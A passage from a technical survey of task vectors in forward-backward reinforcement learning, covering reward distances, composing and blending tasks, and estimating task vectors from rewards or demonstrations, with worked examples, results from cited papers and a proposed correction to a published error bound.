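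Skalse and colleagues therefore use the dynamics. Their STARC distances (Standardised Reward Comparison) remove everything in a reward that cannot affect the ranking of policies, rescale what remains to a length of 1, and measure the distance between the results. In finite environments, two rewards have a STARC distance of zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. The distance also bounds the worst possible loss, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, from above and below up to constant factors. Any other distance with both bounds agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

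One way to carry out the first step is to fix any policy π and replace the reward r(s, a) with

r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s),

where V is the value function of π for r. This is the advantage function of π, the same quantity that determines the best features in Ollivier's analysis. In the two-state world, let π be the policy of always going. The advantage of staying is then r(stay in 1) − ½( r(go) + r(stay in 2) ), and the other two advantages are zero. This gives −0.5 for the original reward in the table and for its shifted and shaped versions, −2.5 for the multiple, and +0.5 for the different task. After rescaling, the first four rewards coincide and the last is opposite to them.

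An exact forward-backward model can compute the advantage under a fixed policy π_z₀ directly from task vectors. The Q-function is F(s, a, z₀)ᵀz_r, and subtracting its value at the policy's own action gives the advantage. Comparing rescaled advantages instead of raw vectors would therefore give the task space a STARC distance without further training. With a trained model, errors in F would carry over into the distance.

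Skalse and colleagues tested how well such distances predict losses on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with the loss between optimal policies was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a STARC distance based on advantages. Measuring lengths differently raised the STARC correlation to 0.873. The distance is harder to estimate from samples: on a simulated robot arm, their estimate between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, when the true distance is 0. The estimates still ranked four alternative rewards in the expected order, with the negated reward furthest away at 1.71.

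*Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022) matches a new task to a skill the agent has already learned, using EPIC instead of the distance between vectors.

EPIC and STARC still assign a nonzero distance to some pairs of tasks that have the same optimal behaviour. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers A to B and B to C, while an agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A under either reward, but the two rewards rank policies differently. Detecting this difference is useful for judging a learned reward, because A may later become unavailable. The difference doesn't matter for an agent that will only follow the best policy in a fixed environment.

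### Regions with the same best policy

For that agent, the natural unit is the set of all rewards for which a given policy π is optimal. In a finite environment, π is optimal for r if M_π r is at least as large as M_π′ r in every state, for every other policy π′. Each condition is a linear inequality in r with no constant term. The rewards that satisfy all of them form a convex cone, so if π is optimal for two rewards, it is also optimal for any sum of positive multiples of them.

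Task vectors depend linearly on rewards, so the vectors of rewards in the span form the same kind of cones in the task space. The cones of finitely many deterministic policies cover the whole space, and neighbouring cones meet at boundaries where both policies are equally good. Scaling a reward by a positive number, adding a constant or shaping it keeps it in its cone, provided the result stays in the span. For the three state-action pairs in the table, the boundary is the plane on which twice the reward for staying in state 1 equals the sum of the other two rewards. The cones are the half-spaces on either side, which is why a shaped reward can be so far from the original without changing the behaviour.

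An invertible matrix C changes angles but maps cones to cones. The environment and the span of B therefore determine which tasks share a policy, while the width of each cone also depends on the choice of coordinates.

Skalse and colleagues describe the same structure in terms of policies. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its discounted visits to every transition, and the points for all policies form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. A reward is a direction in this space, and its best policy is the corner furthest in that direction. Turning the reward slightly usually leaves the same corner furthest, but turning it more can make another corner the furthest.

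The height of the furthest corner is the optimal value. For an exact model, Touati and Ollivier write it as

Q*(s, a) = sup_z F(s, a, z)ᵀz_r,

where the supremum, the least upper bound, runs over all the policies π_z and the agent reaches it at z = z_r. Each policy contributes a linear function of z_r, and the largest of a set of linear functions is convex. The optimal value halfway between two tasks is therefore never more than the average of their optimal values. In the two-state world, the optimal values for an agent in state 1 are 2 for a reward of 1 in state 1 alone and 1 for a reward of 1 in state 2 alone. Halfway between them, at half a point in each state, the optimal value is 1, which is below the average of 1.5.

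F is the slope of this convex function. The slope is constant inside a cone, because the agent follows one policy there and its visits don't change, and it jumps at a crease.

### Small losses and sudden changes of behaviour

Suppose an agent that should use the vector z uses a nearby vector z′ instead. Assume that the model is exact, or at least that it evaluates policies exactly for rewards in the span and that both rewards lie there. Write F_z for F(s, a, z) when a is the action that π_z takes in s. The agent loses

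F_zᵀz − F_z′ᵀz.

The policy π_z′ is optimal for its own reward, so F_z′ᵀz′ − F_zᵀz′ is zero or positive. Adding it to the loss gives

loss ≤ (F_z − F_z′)ᵀ(z − z′) ≤ ‖F_z − F_z′‖ · ‖z − z′‖.

A small distance between vectors therefore implies a small loss of return, provided F is not too long. For orthonormal B, the squared length of F is the average over the data of (M/ρ)², so it is large for a policy that spends its time in states the data rarely cover. At γ = 0.99, an agent that settles in a state that makes up half of the data has an F of length 141. If the state makes up 1% of the data, the length is 1,000. Two rewards that differ by 0.1 in that 1% state and nowhere else have vectors only 0.01 apart, but their values differ by 10 for an agent that stays there.

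Touati and Ollivier prove a version without this weakness. If r̂ is an estimate of the reward r, the loss from using the vector of r̂ is at most 2‖r − r̂‖∞/(1 − γ), plus any loss the model's errors cause on r̂ itself. The bound uses the largest difference between the two rewards at any state and action, so computing it requires knowing the rewards, not just the distance between their vectors.

Tasks with nearby vectors can still require different behaviour. In Touati and Ollivier's example, one action has a reward of 1 and the reward of another rises from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, so the best policy switches actions although returns change by at most 2ε. In the two-state world, suppose the reward is 1 in state 1 and rises from 0.99 to 1.01 in state 2. The task vector moves by 0.014. Before the change, the best agent stays in state 1 forever, and afterwards it moves to state 2 at once and stays there.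 An agent that uses the wrong one of the two vectors loses only 0.01.

The loss is small only when measured by the reward itself. Two nearly identical vectors can give results that differ greatly in ways the reward omits but the user cares about, such as whether the robot leaves the room. The jump also meant that Touati and Ollivier could not prove their error bounds by assuming that F changes gradually with z. Standard neural networks are continuous functions, so a trained F can only approximate the jump with a steep slope and will tend to be least accurate near a crease.

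Behaviour can also stay the same over long distances, since two vectors at opposite edges of a wide cone select the same policy. Vectors on either side of a crease may select policies with almost nothing in common.

### Pictures and measurements

Papers on learned task spaces often include plots made with t-SNE, a method that places high-dimensional points on a page so that close neighbours stay close. Touati and Ollivier plotted the vectors of positions in a continuous maze this way. Positions on opposite sides of a wall were apart in the plots of both F and B, and the walls appeared as dents. This fits the idea that the vectors reflect how an agent can travel rather than distance on the map. Do and colleagues plotted the vectors of robot movements and found separate clusters for walking, running, dancing and other activities. Movements left out of the encoder's training data fell into the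 cluster for the matching activity.

These pictures can't show whether distance in the space measures a difference in behaviour. t-SNE takes the distances as its input and doesn't preserve the sizes of clusters or the gaps between them. Both sets of pictures also show states or movements, while most of the difficulties above concern rewards spread over many states.

*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) proves a result about states for a related family of methods, which learn a set of distinct skills without rewards. In these methods, two outcomes have similar vectors exactly when similar sets of policies reach them. The result relies heavily on the assumption that the model's prediction of which skill led to an outcome changes at a rate between two fixed limits as the outcome's vector changes. It does not cover the forward-backward model.

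Do and colleagues made the most direct measurement. They started with a 256-dimensional space trained on a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. For three other robots, they trained controllers that take a vector from this space as their command. They then trained an encoder on two of the three robots and used it to produce vectors for the third. The cosine similarity compares these vectors with the correct ones, which are the G1's vectors for the same movement. The tracking error is the average error in the robot's joint angles, in radians. The last column gives this encoder's improvement over random vectors as a share of the improvement achieved by an encoder trained on all three robots.

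| Robot left out | Cosine similarity | Error, robot left out | Error, all three in training | Error, random vectors | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3 | 0.63 | 0.183 | 0.165 | 0.337 | 89% |
| N1 | 0.59 | 0.224 | 0.137 | 0.332 | 56% |
| T1 | 0.25 | 0.289 | 0.168 | 0.306 | 13% |

Tracking tended to be better when the vectors were more similar, but the relationship is loose. M3 and N1 have almost the same cosine similarity, yet the encoder closed most of the gap for one and about half for the other. Do and colleagues conclude that cosine distance does not fully capture performance. They suggest that a vector some distance from the correct one still works if it falls in the right cluster of behaviour. That would make sense if each behaviour occupied a wide region, but they did not test this explanation separately.

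They also describe a cosine similarity of 0.63 as far from the correct vector. But two random directions in 256 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.06 in magnitude, so 0.63 is close by that standard. The vectors of real movements are not random and may be more alike, so a given cosine is hard to interpret without comparing many pairs of different behaviours.

Three robots are too few to establish a relationship. They also differ in body and controller, not only in the accuracy of their vectors. The controllers learned to follow the vectors after the space was complete, so they may tolerate errors that the original policies π_z would not. A cleaner test would use one robot and its policies π_z, move the task vector by known amounts in many directions, and measure how much the visited states change.

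## Adding, subtracting and blending tasks

A task vector is the average of r(s)B(s) over the data, so the vector for a weighted sum of rewards, αr + βr′, is αz_r + βz_r′. This holds for any B, even an untrained network, and doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, as distances and angles in the task space do. Whether the summed vector also selects good behaviour depends on how well F and B represent the combined reward.

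### Which quantities add up

If the representation is exact, the policy at the summed vector is optimal for the summed reward, because the theorem that covers each reward also covers their sum. If F is only the best fit for a given B, the agent optimizes the sum of the projected rewards. The parts that projection removes also add up, so in the worst case the bound on the lost return is ten times as large for a sum of ten tasks as for one.

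Optimal values don't add up across rewards, as the two-state world showed, and neither do optimal policies. The best choice for a sum of rewards may not be the best for either reward alone. Suppose an agent chooses one of three shops. The bakery is worth 3 for bread and nothing for cheese, the dairy is worth 3 for cheese and nothing for bread, and the supermarket is worth 2 for each. An agent that wants both does best at the supermarket, where it gets 4. Mixing the two old policies gives only 3, because the agent still goes to either the bakery or the dairy. Adding the task vectors gives the right answer if the representation is exact, because F takes the sum as a new input.

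Two details can change the weights in a sum of task vectors without anyone noticing. First, many implementations rescale task vectors to a fixed length. Doing so before adding them discards the relative size of the rewards, so the rescaling has to come after the addition. Second, the shortcut of using B(g) as the vector for a goal g amounts to a reward of 1/ρ(g) at the goal. This is harmless for a single goal, but if one goal makes up 1% of the data and another 4%, the sum of their B vectors represents a reward of 100 at the first and 25 at the second.

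### The combined tasks of 2021

Touati and Ollivier used sums to define three tasks that an agent trained only to reach single goals can't perform after training. They published example trajectories from their two mazes and Ms. Pacman.

The first task was to reach a goal g₀ while avoiding forbidden positions g₁ to g_k, with the vector

z = B(g₀) − λ Σ B(gᵢ).

The constant λ sets the size of the penalty and must also compensate for the unknown factors ρ(gᵢ). In the examples, the agent reached its goal and avoided the forbidden positions. In Ms. Pacman, it took a longer route because a monster suddenly appeared on the best one.

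The second task was to go to the nearer of two goals, for which they used B(g₀) + B(g₁). The agent again succeeded, and a contour plot of the learned values in the continuous maze showed a separate basin of attraction around each goal. This task tests F better than a single goal does, because the optimal Q-function for the pair is not a weighted sum of the Q-functions for the two goals.

The third task placed a small reward next to the agent's starting position and a larger one further away. The right choice depends on the discount factor. Suppose the larger reward is 20 steps further off and the agent receives either reward at every step it stays there. The larger reward is then the better choice only if it is at least 1.2 times as large as the small one at γ = 0.99, the value in the mazes, or 8.2 times as large at γ = 0.9, the value in Ms. Pacman.

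All of this evidence is qualitative. Touati and Ollivier gave no success rates for the combined tasks, so the examples show that addition can work in a trained model but not how often it works.

### Two goals on a cycle

Adding task vectors can fail in the ring of 12 states. Two features are enough there to reach any single goal, and the agent always steps towards the direction of its task vector.

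Now add the vectors for goals 0 and 4:

B(0) + B(4) = (1, 0) + (−0.5, 0.87) = (0.5, 0.87) = B(2).

The sum is exactly the vector for reaching state 2. The agent walks there, stays, and collects no reward. Making one goal more valuable doesn't help much. If goal 0 is worth twice as much as goal 4, the sum points to state 1, which has no reward either. The agent stops at goal 0 only when that goal is worth at least about 3.7 times as much as goal 4.

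Goals 0 and 6 lie opposite each other, so their vectors add up to (0, 0). Every action then scores zero, and the agent does not favor any direction over another.

Subtraction can fail in the same way. With a goal at state 0 and an equal penalty at state 1, the vector B(0) − B(1) points midway between states 9 and 10, so the agent stops two or three steps short of its goal. With the penalty at state 6, the difference is 2B(0), and the agent reaches its goal.

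Fixing this requires adding patterns to B that vary faster around the ring. A better F would not help, because with these two features the projection of the reward for goals 0 and 4 is highest at state 2, so even an agent that optimized this projected reward perfectly would go there. The table gives the projected reward when all states are equally common and B contains patterns of one wave, then one and two waves, then one to three waves. Each pattern takes two features, a sine and a cosine.

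| Features | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.06 | −0.33 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With four features, the agent no longer goes to state 2, but it may stop at state 5 instead of 4, or at state 11 instead of 0. With six features, the two goals are the highest points on the ring, and an agent that optimizes the projected reward goes to the nearer one. Goals 0 and 6 need only four features, because their vectors cancel in the one-wave pattern and reinforce each other in the two-wave pattern. A space that handles single goals perfectly can therefore be too small for their sums, but twelve features are enough to represent every reward on the states exactly.

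### Tasks that are not sums of rewards

A penalty doesn't guarantee that an agent will obey a strict constraint, because the agent will still enter a forbidden state if the shortcut gains more than the penalty takes away. Suppose a goal gives a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99. The direct route takes 5 steps and crosses a forbidden square on step 2, while the detour takes 15 steps. The routes are worth 95.1 and 86.0 before the penalty, so the agent crosses the square unless λ is at least about 9.3. A designer who doesn't know the routes in advance can't tell whether a given λ is large enough. Making λ much larger than necessary is also risky in a small space, because the projected penalty spreads to permitted states, as it does on the ring.

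If one reward is 1 wherever condition A holds and another is 1 wherever B holds, the reward that requires both is their product. Their sum is 2 where both hold, but it is also 1 where only one holds, so an agent may choose a nearby state that satisfies only A if the states that satisfy both are far away. When some states satisfy only A and others only B, no weighted sum of the two rewards equals the product, so the product's task vector has to be computed as a new average over the data.

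**Ordered sequences.** A reward function scores the current state, but if the task is to visit A and then B, the reward at B has to depend on whether the agent has already been to A. A reward function can express this if the state records the visit, as it does when the agent picks up a key at A. Otherwise the designer has to add a record of progress to the state and train on the extended state, or switch task vectors when the agent reaches A.

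Other research builds such tasks with logic. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman introduced a Boolean task algebra in 2020, and later work on "skill machines" used temporal logic, which can express order. *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (2026) continues the work on the algebra.

Some goals depend on the whole pattern of an agent's visits to states rather than on a sum of rewards, such as visiting all states evenly, matching another agent's habits, or doing well on the worse of two rewards. A general utility is any differentiable function of the discounted visits, and an ordinary return is the special case in which that function is linear.

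The policies of a standard forward-backward model may be too limited for these objectives. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one state and two actions, in which the agent should use both actions equally often. The agent has to choose at random, but an exact forward-backward model may contain only two policies, one that always takes the first action and one that always takes the second. One of these is optimal for any given reward function, but both are as bad as possible for this objective.

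### Searching a space of random policies

Bagatella and colleagues' method, Soft Forward-Backward, keeps the requirement that FᵀB reproduce each policy's visits. It changes how the policy chooses actions. In place of the single highest-scoring action, π_z gives each action a probability proportional to

exp( F(s, a, z)ᵀz + H(s, a, z) ),

where H is the expected discounted entropy, or randomness, of the agent's later choices. Each policy is then optimal for its reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. Bagatella and colleagues prove this for exact representations in finite environments.

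They also prove that for every general utility and any tolerance above zero, some task vector selects a policy whose value is within that tolerance of the best achievable.

1. Take any policy π that gives every action some chance, and define the reward r(s, a) = log π(a|s). For an agent that follows another policy π′, the expected reward plus entropy in a state is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π′ from π. This is never positive and is zero when the two policies agree. So π is optimal for this reward with the bonus, and the family contains it.
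2. The best policy for the utility may rule out some actions. Mix it with a small share α of uniformly random choice, so that every action has some chance. The discounted visits, scaled to sum to 1, then change by at most 2α/(1 − γ) in total. Because the utility is a continuous function of the visits, a small enough α keeps the loss below any tolerance.

The result shows that a good vector exists but gives no formula for it. A general utility has no reward function, so the vector usually can't be computed as an average over the data. Bagatella and colleagues therefore draw 1,024 random vectors, predict the state visits of each vector's policy, evaluate the utility on those predictions and keep the best vector. They predict the visits either by weighting stored states by FᵀB or by training a separate generative model, which is more accurate but takes more compute.

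Shrinking all task vectors into a ball of radius 1 makes the search practical. The centre gives uniformly random behaviour, and vectors near the surface give nearly deterministic behaviour. Unlike in a standard forward-backward space, the length of a task vector therefore affects behaviour, and doubling a reward makes the agent less random.

The main test was a simple environment in which the agent picks a point on a plane and stays there. The scores below range from roughly 0 to 1 and are averages over three training runs. Both methods used the generative model for their predictions.

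| Objective | Forward-backward | Soft Forward-Backward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Imitate an agent that varies its choice | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Visit points as evenly as possible | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Spend much time in a region, but under 90% | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Do well on the worse of two opposed rewards | 0.79 | 0.96 |

The result for the constrained task is the least certain, at 0.65 with a 95% interval of ±0.52. The method also depends heavily on good predictions. Without the generative model, its average over all seven objectives fell from 0.89 to 0.63, below the 0.68 that the standard method reached with a generative model.

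The gains were uneven across four standard simulations (a walker, a cheetah, a quadruped and a maze). For the walker, the entropy of visited states and actions together rose from 9.9 to 18.0, but the entropy of the states alone rose only from 12.6 to 14.0. Much of the combined gain came from varying the actions, which any random policy does. The two objectives closest to combining tasks were keeping the slower of two speeds high and moving fast in one direction while satisfying a constraint. The methods did not clearly differ on either objective in any of the four simulations. Bagatella and colleagues suggest that deterministic policies may be good enough for these objectives in some environments. They also note that capturing every random policy would require infinitely many dimensions, whereas their experiments used 50.

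### Blending between two tasks

Moving in a straight line from one task vector to another gradually shifts weight from the first reward to the second. The theorems about sums identify the reward the agent optimizes at each point, but they don't guarantee that its behaviour will look like a blend. With an exact representation, an agent given the midpoint between the vectors for two distant goals still goes to one of them.

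On the ring with two features, an agent given the midpoint between goals 0 and 4 goes to state 2. This fails to collect both rewards, but it would suit an animator who wanted a pose between two others. A smooth blend can therefore arise because the space is too small to represent the two rewards separately, so it is not evidence that the representation is accurate.

In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) tried addition and blending on a real Unitree G1 robot. They trained one forward-backward policy in simulation and steered it with task vectors. They got the robot to walk backwards with its arms up by adding a reward for raised arms to rewards for movement. This is a favourable case because the rewards concern different parts of the body and one motion can satisfy both.

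To blend two skills, they used spherical interpolation, which moves along the arc between two vectors of equal length. If θ is the angle between the vectors and t runs from 0 to 1, the result is

z(t) = [ sin((1 − t)θ) z₀ + sin(tθ) z₁ ] / sin θ.

For any t strictly between 0 and 1, this is still a sum with positive weights, so it corresponds to a mixture of the two rewards. The weights differ slightly from those of linear interpolation. At θ = 90° and t = 0.25, their ratio is 2.4 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. At the midpoint the weights are equal, so the vector points in the same direction as z₀ + z₁.

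Li and colleagues ran midpoint vectors on simulated and real robots and reported meaningful intermediate skills. They show pictures but don't measure how intermediate the motion was or how often blending failed. The optimality theorem doesn't strictly cover their policy, because the training objective adds other terms to F(s, a, z)ᵀz: a score for human-like movement and penalties for movements that could damage the robot. The score may help the blends look natural, since it favours human-like movement throughout the task space, including between known skills.

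In Soft Forward-Backward, an agent's discounted visits provably change smoothly with its task vector if the representation is exact and the vectors determine the rewards. Bagatella and colleagues note that this fails for the standard model and that a straight line between vectors need not give a straight line in visits.

A smooth change in behavior between tasks also doesn't guarantee intermediate actions. Suppose an agent has one state and two actions, which earn rewards of 10 and 0 in one task and 0 and 10 in the other. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, it takes the first action 88% of the time when the blended rewards are 6 and 4, and half the time when both are 5. Blending changes only how often it takes each action, so a robot could alternate between two motions without ever performing one in between.

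### Planning with sequences of task vectors

A planner can handle ordered tasks by changing the vector as the agent acts. To choose between sequences, it needs to predict what each one will achieve.

Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models*, prove a formula for this. The agent starts with policy π_z₁ and switches to π_z₂ with probability α at each step, after which it stays with the second policy. The first policy then has an effective discount factor β = γ(1 − α), because it continues only if the run doesn't end and the agent doesn't switch. To estimate the value of the sequence:

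1. Draw a future state S₁ from the first policy's successor measure, computed with discount β and scaled to sum to 1.
2. Starting from S₁, draw a state S₂ from the second policy's successor measure, computed with discount γ and scaled in the same way.
3. Compute ( w₁r(S₁) + w₂r(S₂) ) / (1 − γ), where w₁ = (1 − γ)/(1 − β) and w₂ = (γ − β)/(1 − β).

With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, β is 0.81 and the weights are 0.53 and 0.47. If the reward is 0 at S₁ and 1 at S₂, the estimate is 4.7. On average, the estimate exactly equals the value of the sequence, counting rewards from the next state on. The formula extends to any number of policies and holds for any reward, so the planner needs no new training for a new task.

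This theorem supports evaluating a sequence, provided the model of future states is accurate. It doesn't guarantee that a planner will find the best sequence or that the available policies can solve the task. Farebrother and colleagues learned such a model and tested it on simulated navigation and manipulation. On long tasks, planning over policies gave a 200% relative improvement over planning individual actions.

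In *Action-Aligned Latent Planning for Versatile Humanoid Loco-Manipulation*, Lin, Shi and Liu (2026) trained a planner that sends task vectors to a forward-backward policy on the Unitree G1. The planner uses a depth camera and updates its plan five times a second. The policy stays frozen and turns the current vector into joint commands 50 times a second, so it can react to a slip or a push between updates.

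They trained separate experts to pick up a box, open a door and grasp an object. For each expert, they then trained a network to choose vectors that make the frozen policy act as the expert would. Many vectors can produce nearly the same action, so they added a term that keeps each vector close to B(s), where s is the robot's current state. They then recorded 20,000 runs per skill and trained a single planner on the recorded vectors. The table gives success rates (%) in simulation over 128 variations of each task.

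| Method | Box | Door | Grasp | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original experts | 100.0 | 89.3 | 97.0 | 95.4 |
| Separate vector network for each skill | 81.9 | 83.5 | 52.9 | 72.8 |
| One planner for all skills | 42.1 | 53.5 | 30.3 | 42.0 |
| Replay of a recorded vector sequence | 11.2 | 12.2 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| Planner that outputs body motions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.6 | 3.5 |

A planner that output joint commands directly never succeeded. Task vectors therefore worked far better than the other two kinds of output, although more than half of the attempts with them still failed. The low score for replay shows that the sequence has to respond to what the robot sees. The drop from 95.4% to 72.8% comes from expressing the experts' behaviour through the frozen policy, and it was largest for grasping, which requires the finest control.

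On the real robot, the planner succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts with the box, 4 of 10 with the door and 2 of 10 at grasping. Lin and colleagues also show one run in which the robot opens a door, picks up a box and carries it back through the doorway as its commands change. No theorem guarantees that such a chain will work, and the evidence for chaining is a few example runs. The network selected the vectors mainly for the actions they produce, so the vectors need not correspond to any reward for the task.

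## Finding a task's vector from rewards, demonstrations or trial

Lin and colleagues had to train an expert for each skill before they could choose its task vectors. A forward-backward model is meant to avoid this step. The user supplies a goal, a reward formula or a set of observed rewards, and a single evaluation or average of B gives the task vector.

### Goals, formulas and samples

The vector for a goal state g is B(g), computed in one pass through a network. The task is then to match everything in g that B takes as input. If B receives a robot's full pose and velocity, the robot has to be at a given position in that exact pose and at that velocity. To specify only the position, the user can average B over stored states in which the robot is there. The goal should also be a state the robot can hold, which rules out a pose from the middle of a jump. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025),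 in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, tested goal-reaching on 50 hand-picked stable poses.

If the reward is a known formula, the user evaluates r(s)B(s) at stored training states and takes the average. If the reward is unknown but observable, the agent can average over N observed rewards:

ẑ = (1/N) Σ rᵢ B(sᵢ).

The agent can also fit a model r̂ to the observed rewards and average r̂(s)B(s) over the stored states. The bound given earlier for an estimated reward, Proposition 10 of Touati and Ollivier, applies here. If r̂ is wrong by at most e in any state, the loss is at most 2e/(1 − γ), apart from any loss from errors in F and B. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 gives a bound of 20, even if the error occurs only in a state the agent would never visit.

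### How the error shrinks with more samples

Theorem 12 of Touati and Ollivier covers the direct average. It assumes that the N states are independent draws from the data distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, it puts the loss at no more than

ε + 2/(1 − γ) · √( ζ(B) d (v + Var r) / (Nδ) ).

Here ε is the loss from errors in F and B, v is a limit on the variance of the noise in each observed reward, and Var r is the variance of the reward over the data. The skewness ζ(B) measures how sharply functions in the span of B can peak. It is the largest possible ratio of such a function's greatest absolute value to its root-mean-square over the data.

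The proof takes four steps.

1. Choose coordinates in which B is orthonormal, and let r̂(s) = r(s) + B(s)ᵀ(ẑ − z_r). The task vector of r̂ is exactly ẑ, so Proposition 10 applies.
2. The difference r̂ − r lies in the span of B and has a root-mean-square of ‖ẑ − z_r‖. Its greatest absolute value is therefore at most ζ(B)‖ẑ − z_r‖.
3. The average of ‖ẑ − z_r‖² is at most d/N times a variance term.
4. Markov's inequality turns this average into a statement that holds with probability 1 − δ.

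Two details of the published formula don't follow from these steps. Squaring the bound in step 2 gives ζ(B)², but the formula has ζ(B). The variance of the reward is also the wrong quantity in step 3. A constant reward has no variance, yet ẑ still depends on which states happen to be in the sample. The largest squared reward, sup r², works in its place, and the corrected bound is

ε + 2ζ(B)/(1 − γ) · √( d (v + sup r²) / (Nδ) ).

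Both the theorem and its proof need the second correction. In the two-state world with balanced data and γ = 0.5, suppose the reward is 1,000 in state 1 and 1,001 in state 2. Going is better than staying by 1. In a sample of 1,000 states, state 1 is in the majority 49% of the time. When it is, the average makes state 1 look more rewarding, so the agent stays and loses 1. This contradicts the published formula, which implies for δ = 0.4 that a loss above 0.17 happens at most 40% of the time. Subtracting the sample's mean reward before averaging makes the agent go.

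The error still falls as 1/√N, so quadrupling the number of samples halves it. The bound also still contains the factor √(d/N), but this factor alone understates the effect of d because ζ(B) grows with d. For an orthonormal B, ζ(B) is the length of the longest vector B(s). The squared lengths average d, so the longest is at least √d. Doubling d therefore requires at least four times as many samples to keep the same bound.

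In practice the bound is very loose. With 50 dimensions, γ = 0.99, δ = 0.1 and 50,000 noise-free rewards between −1 and 1, the bound on the loss is at least 141, while the returns of any two policies can differ by at most 200.

The dependence on d is a real effect. With one component of B per state, the sample average represents a reward that is zero in every state outside the sample. A perfect model will then optimise this overfitted reward. A smaller d restricts the estimated reward to linear combinations of a few features, which extend it to unobserved states.

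Suppose the reward on the ring of 12 states follows a cosine, falling from 1 at state 0 to −1 at state 6. The agent has seen the reward only in states 2, 5 and 11, where it is 0.5, −0.87 and 0.87. With twelve features, the agent heads for state 11, the best state it has seen. With the two features of a single wave, the sample average points within 14° of state 0, so the agent goes to state 0 and stays there, even though it has never observed the reward in that state. This works because the true reward is a single wave. The same smoothing would blur a reward with finer detail.

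Touati and Ollivier therefore suggest a small d when training data and reward samples are both scarce. If training data are plentiful but reward samples are scarce, they expect a separate reward model to do better than the direct average.

### Rewards from a different mix of states

The direct average requires states to appear in the same proportions as in the training data. An agent that collects rewards while following its learned policies will visit states in different proportions. In the two-state world, suppose the reward is 1 in state 1 and 3 in state 2, so the agent should go. With B(1) = (1, 0), B(2) = (0, 1) and balanced training data, the correct vector is (0.5, 1.5). If 90% of the observed rewards come from state 1, the average is (0.9, 0.3) and the agent stays.

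Proposition 15 of Touati and Ollivier corrects this. It fits the observed rewards by linear regression on the components of B and then computes the task vector of the fitted reward under the training distribution:

ẑ = (Cov_ρ B)(Cov_test B)⁻¹ E_test[rB].

Cov_test B and E_test are averages over the newly observed states. In the example, the regression recovers the rewards (1, 3), and multiplying them by Cov_ρ B, which is half the identity matrix, gives (0.5, 1.5). The agent needs only the d × d matrix Cov_ρ B from training, so it can discard the training data.

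If the reward lies in the span of B, the correction is exact for any mix of states that makes Cov_test B invertible. In that case it also removes the sampling error in the example with rewards of 1,000 and 1,001, because regression recovers both rewards once each state has appeared.

For other rewards, the result depends on the states in which the agent has observed rewards. In the three-state example, B(3) = B(1) + B(2), and the agent must move from state 1 to state 2 or state 3 and stay there. Suppose the reward is (1, 4, 0). With equal data from all three states, the fitted reward is (−2/3, 7/3, 5/3), and the agent correctly chooses state 2. If it has observed rewards only in states 1 and 2, the fit is exact for those states but predicts a reward of 5 in state 3, so the agent goes there and receives 0.

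### Task vectors from demonstrations

Sometimes the user can show a behaviour but can't write down a reward for it. Tirinzoni and colleagues represent a demonstration by the average of B over its n states,

z = (1/n) Σ B(sᵢ),

a method they credit to Pirotta and colleagues (2024). The demonstration doesn't need to include actions.

This average is also the task vector of a particular reward. If ρ_demo(s) is the share of the demonstration spent in s, then

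E_demo[B] = E_ρ[ (ρ_demo/ρ) B ],

so the implied reward is ρ_demo(s)/ρ(s). It is high in states that are more common in the demonstration than in the training data. Recovering a reward from behaviour is known as inverse reinforcement learning. The usual approach looks for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal, whereas this formula simply rewards the states that appear.

Maximising that reward may not reproduce the behaviour. Suppose a demonstrator divides its time 40 to 60 between two rooms that are equally common in the training data. The implied rewards are 0.8 and 1.2, so an agent that can stay in the second room will do so. The average also discards the order of the states. On the ring with two features, a full lap averages to (0, 0), which rewards no state more than another. With enough features, the lap implies a reward of 1 everywhere, so standing still earns as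 much as walking. The humanoid in Tirinzoni and colleagues' experiments avoids part of this problem because its state includes velocities, so walking and standing have different vectors.

No method can recover the demonstrator's reward from the behaviour alone, because a whole cone of rewards shares the same optimal policy, and a reward of zero makes every behaviour optimal. An agent that only has to repeat the behaviour can use any reward for which that behaviour is the unique optimum. But if the agent starts somewhere the demonstration never went, rewards that agree along the demonstrated path may make different actions optimal.

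Tirinzoni and colleagues supplement the implied reward with a bonus for imitating recorded motion. They trained their model, FB-CPR, on 8,902 motion-capture recordings totalling about 29 hours. One network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish states in a recording from states the policy visits when given that recording's vector. The policy gets the bonus for visiting states that the discriminator classifies as coming from the recording. This pushes the policy at each recording's vector towards the recorded motion, even where the implied reward would favour something else. The method also assumes that one policy in the family can produce each recording, which is only approximately true because the recordings contain noise and people change what they are doing.

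Another option for the Unitree G1 robot's BFM-Zero policy is to represent a motion as a sequence of state vectors, which preserves their order (Swaminathan, Sood and colleagues, 2026, *Latent Jacobian Steer*).

### Searching beyond the formula's vector

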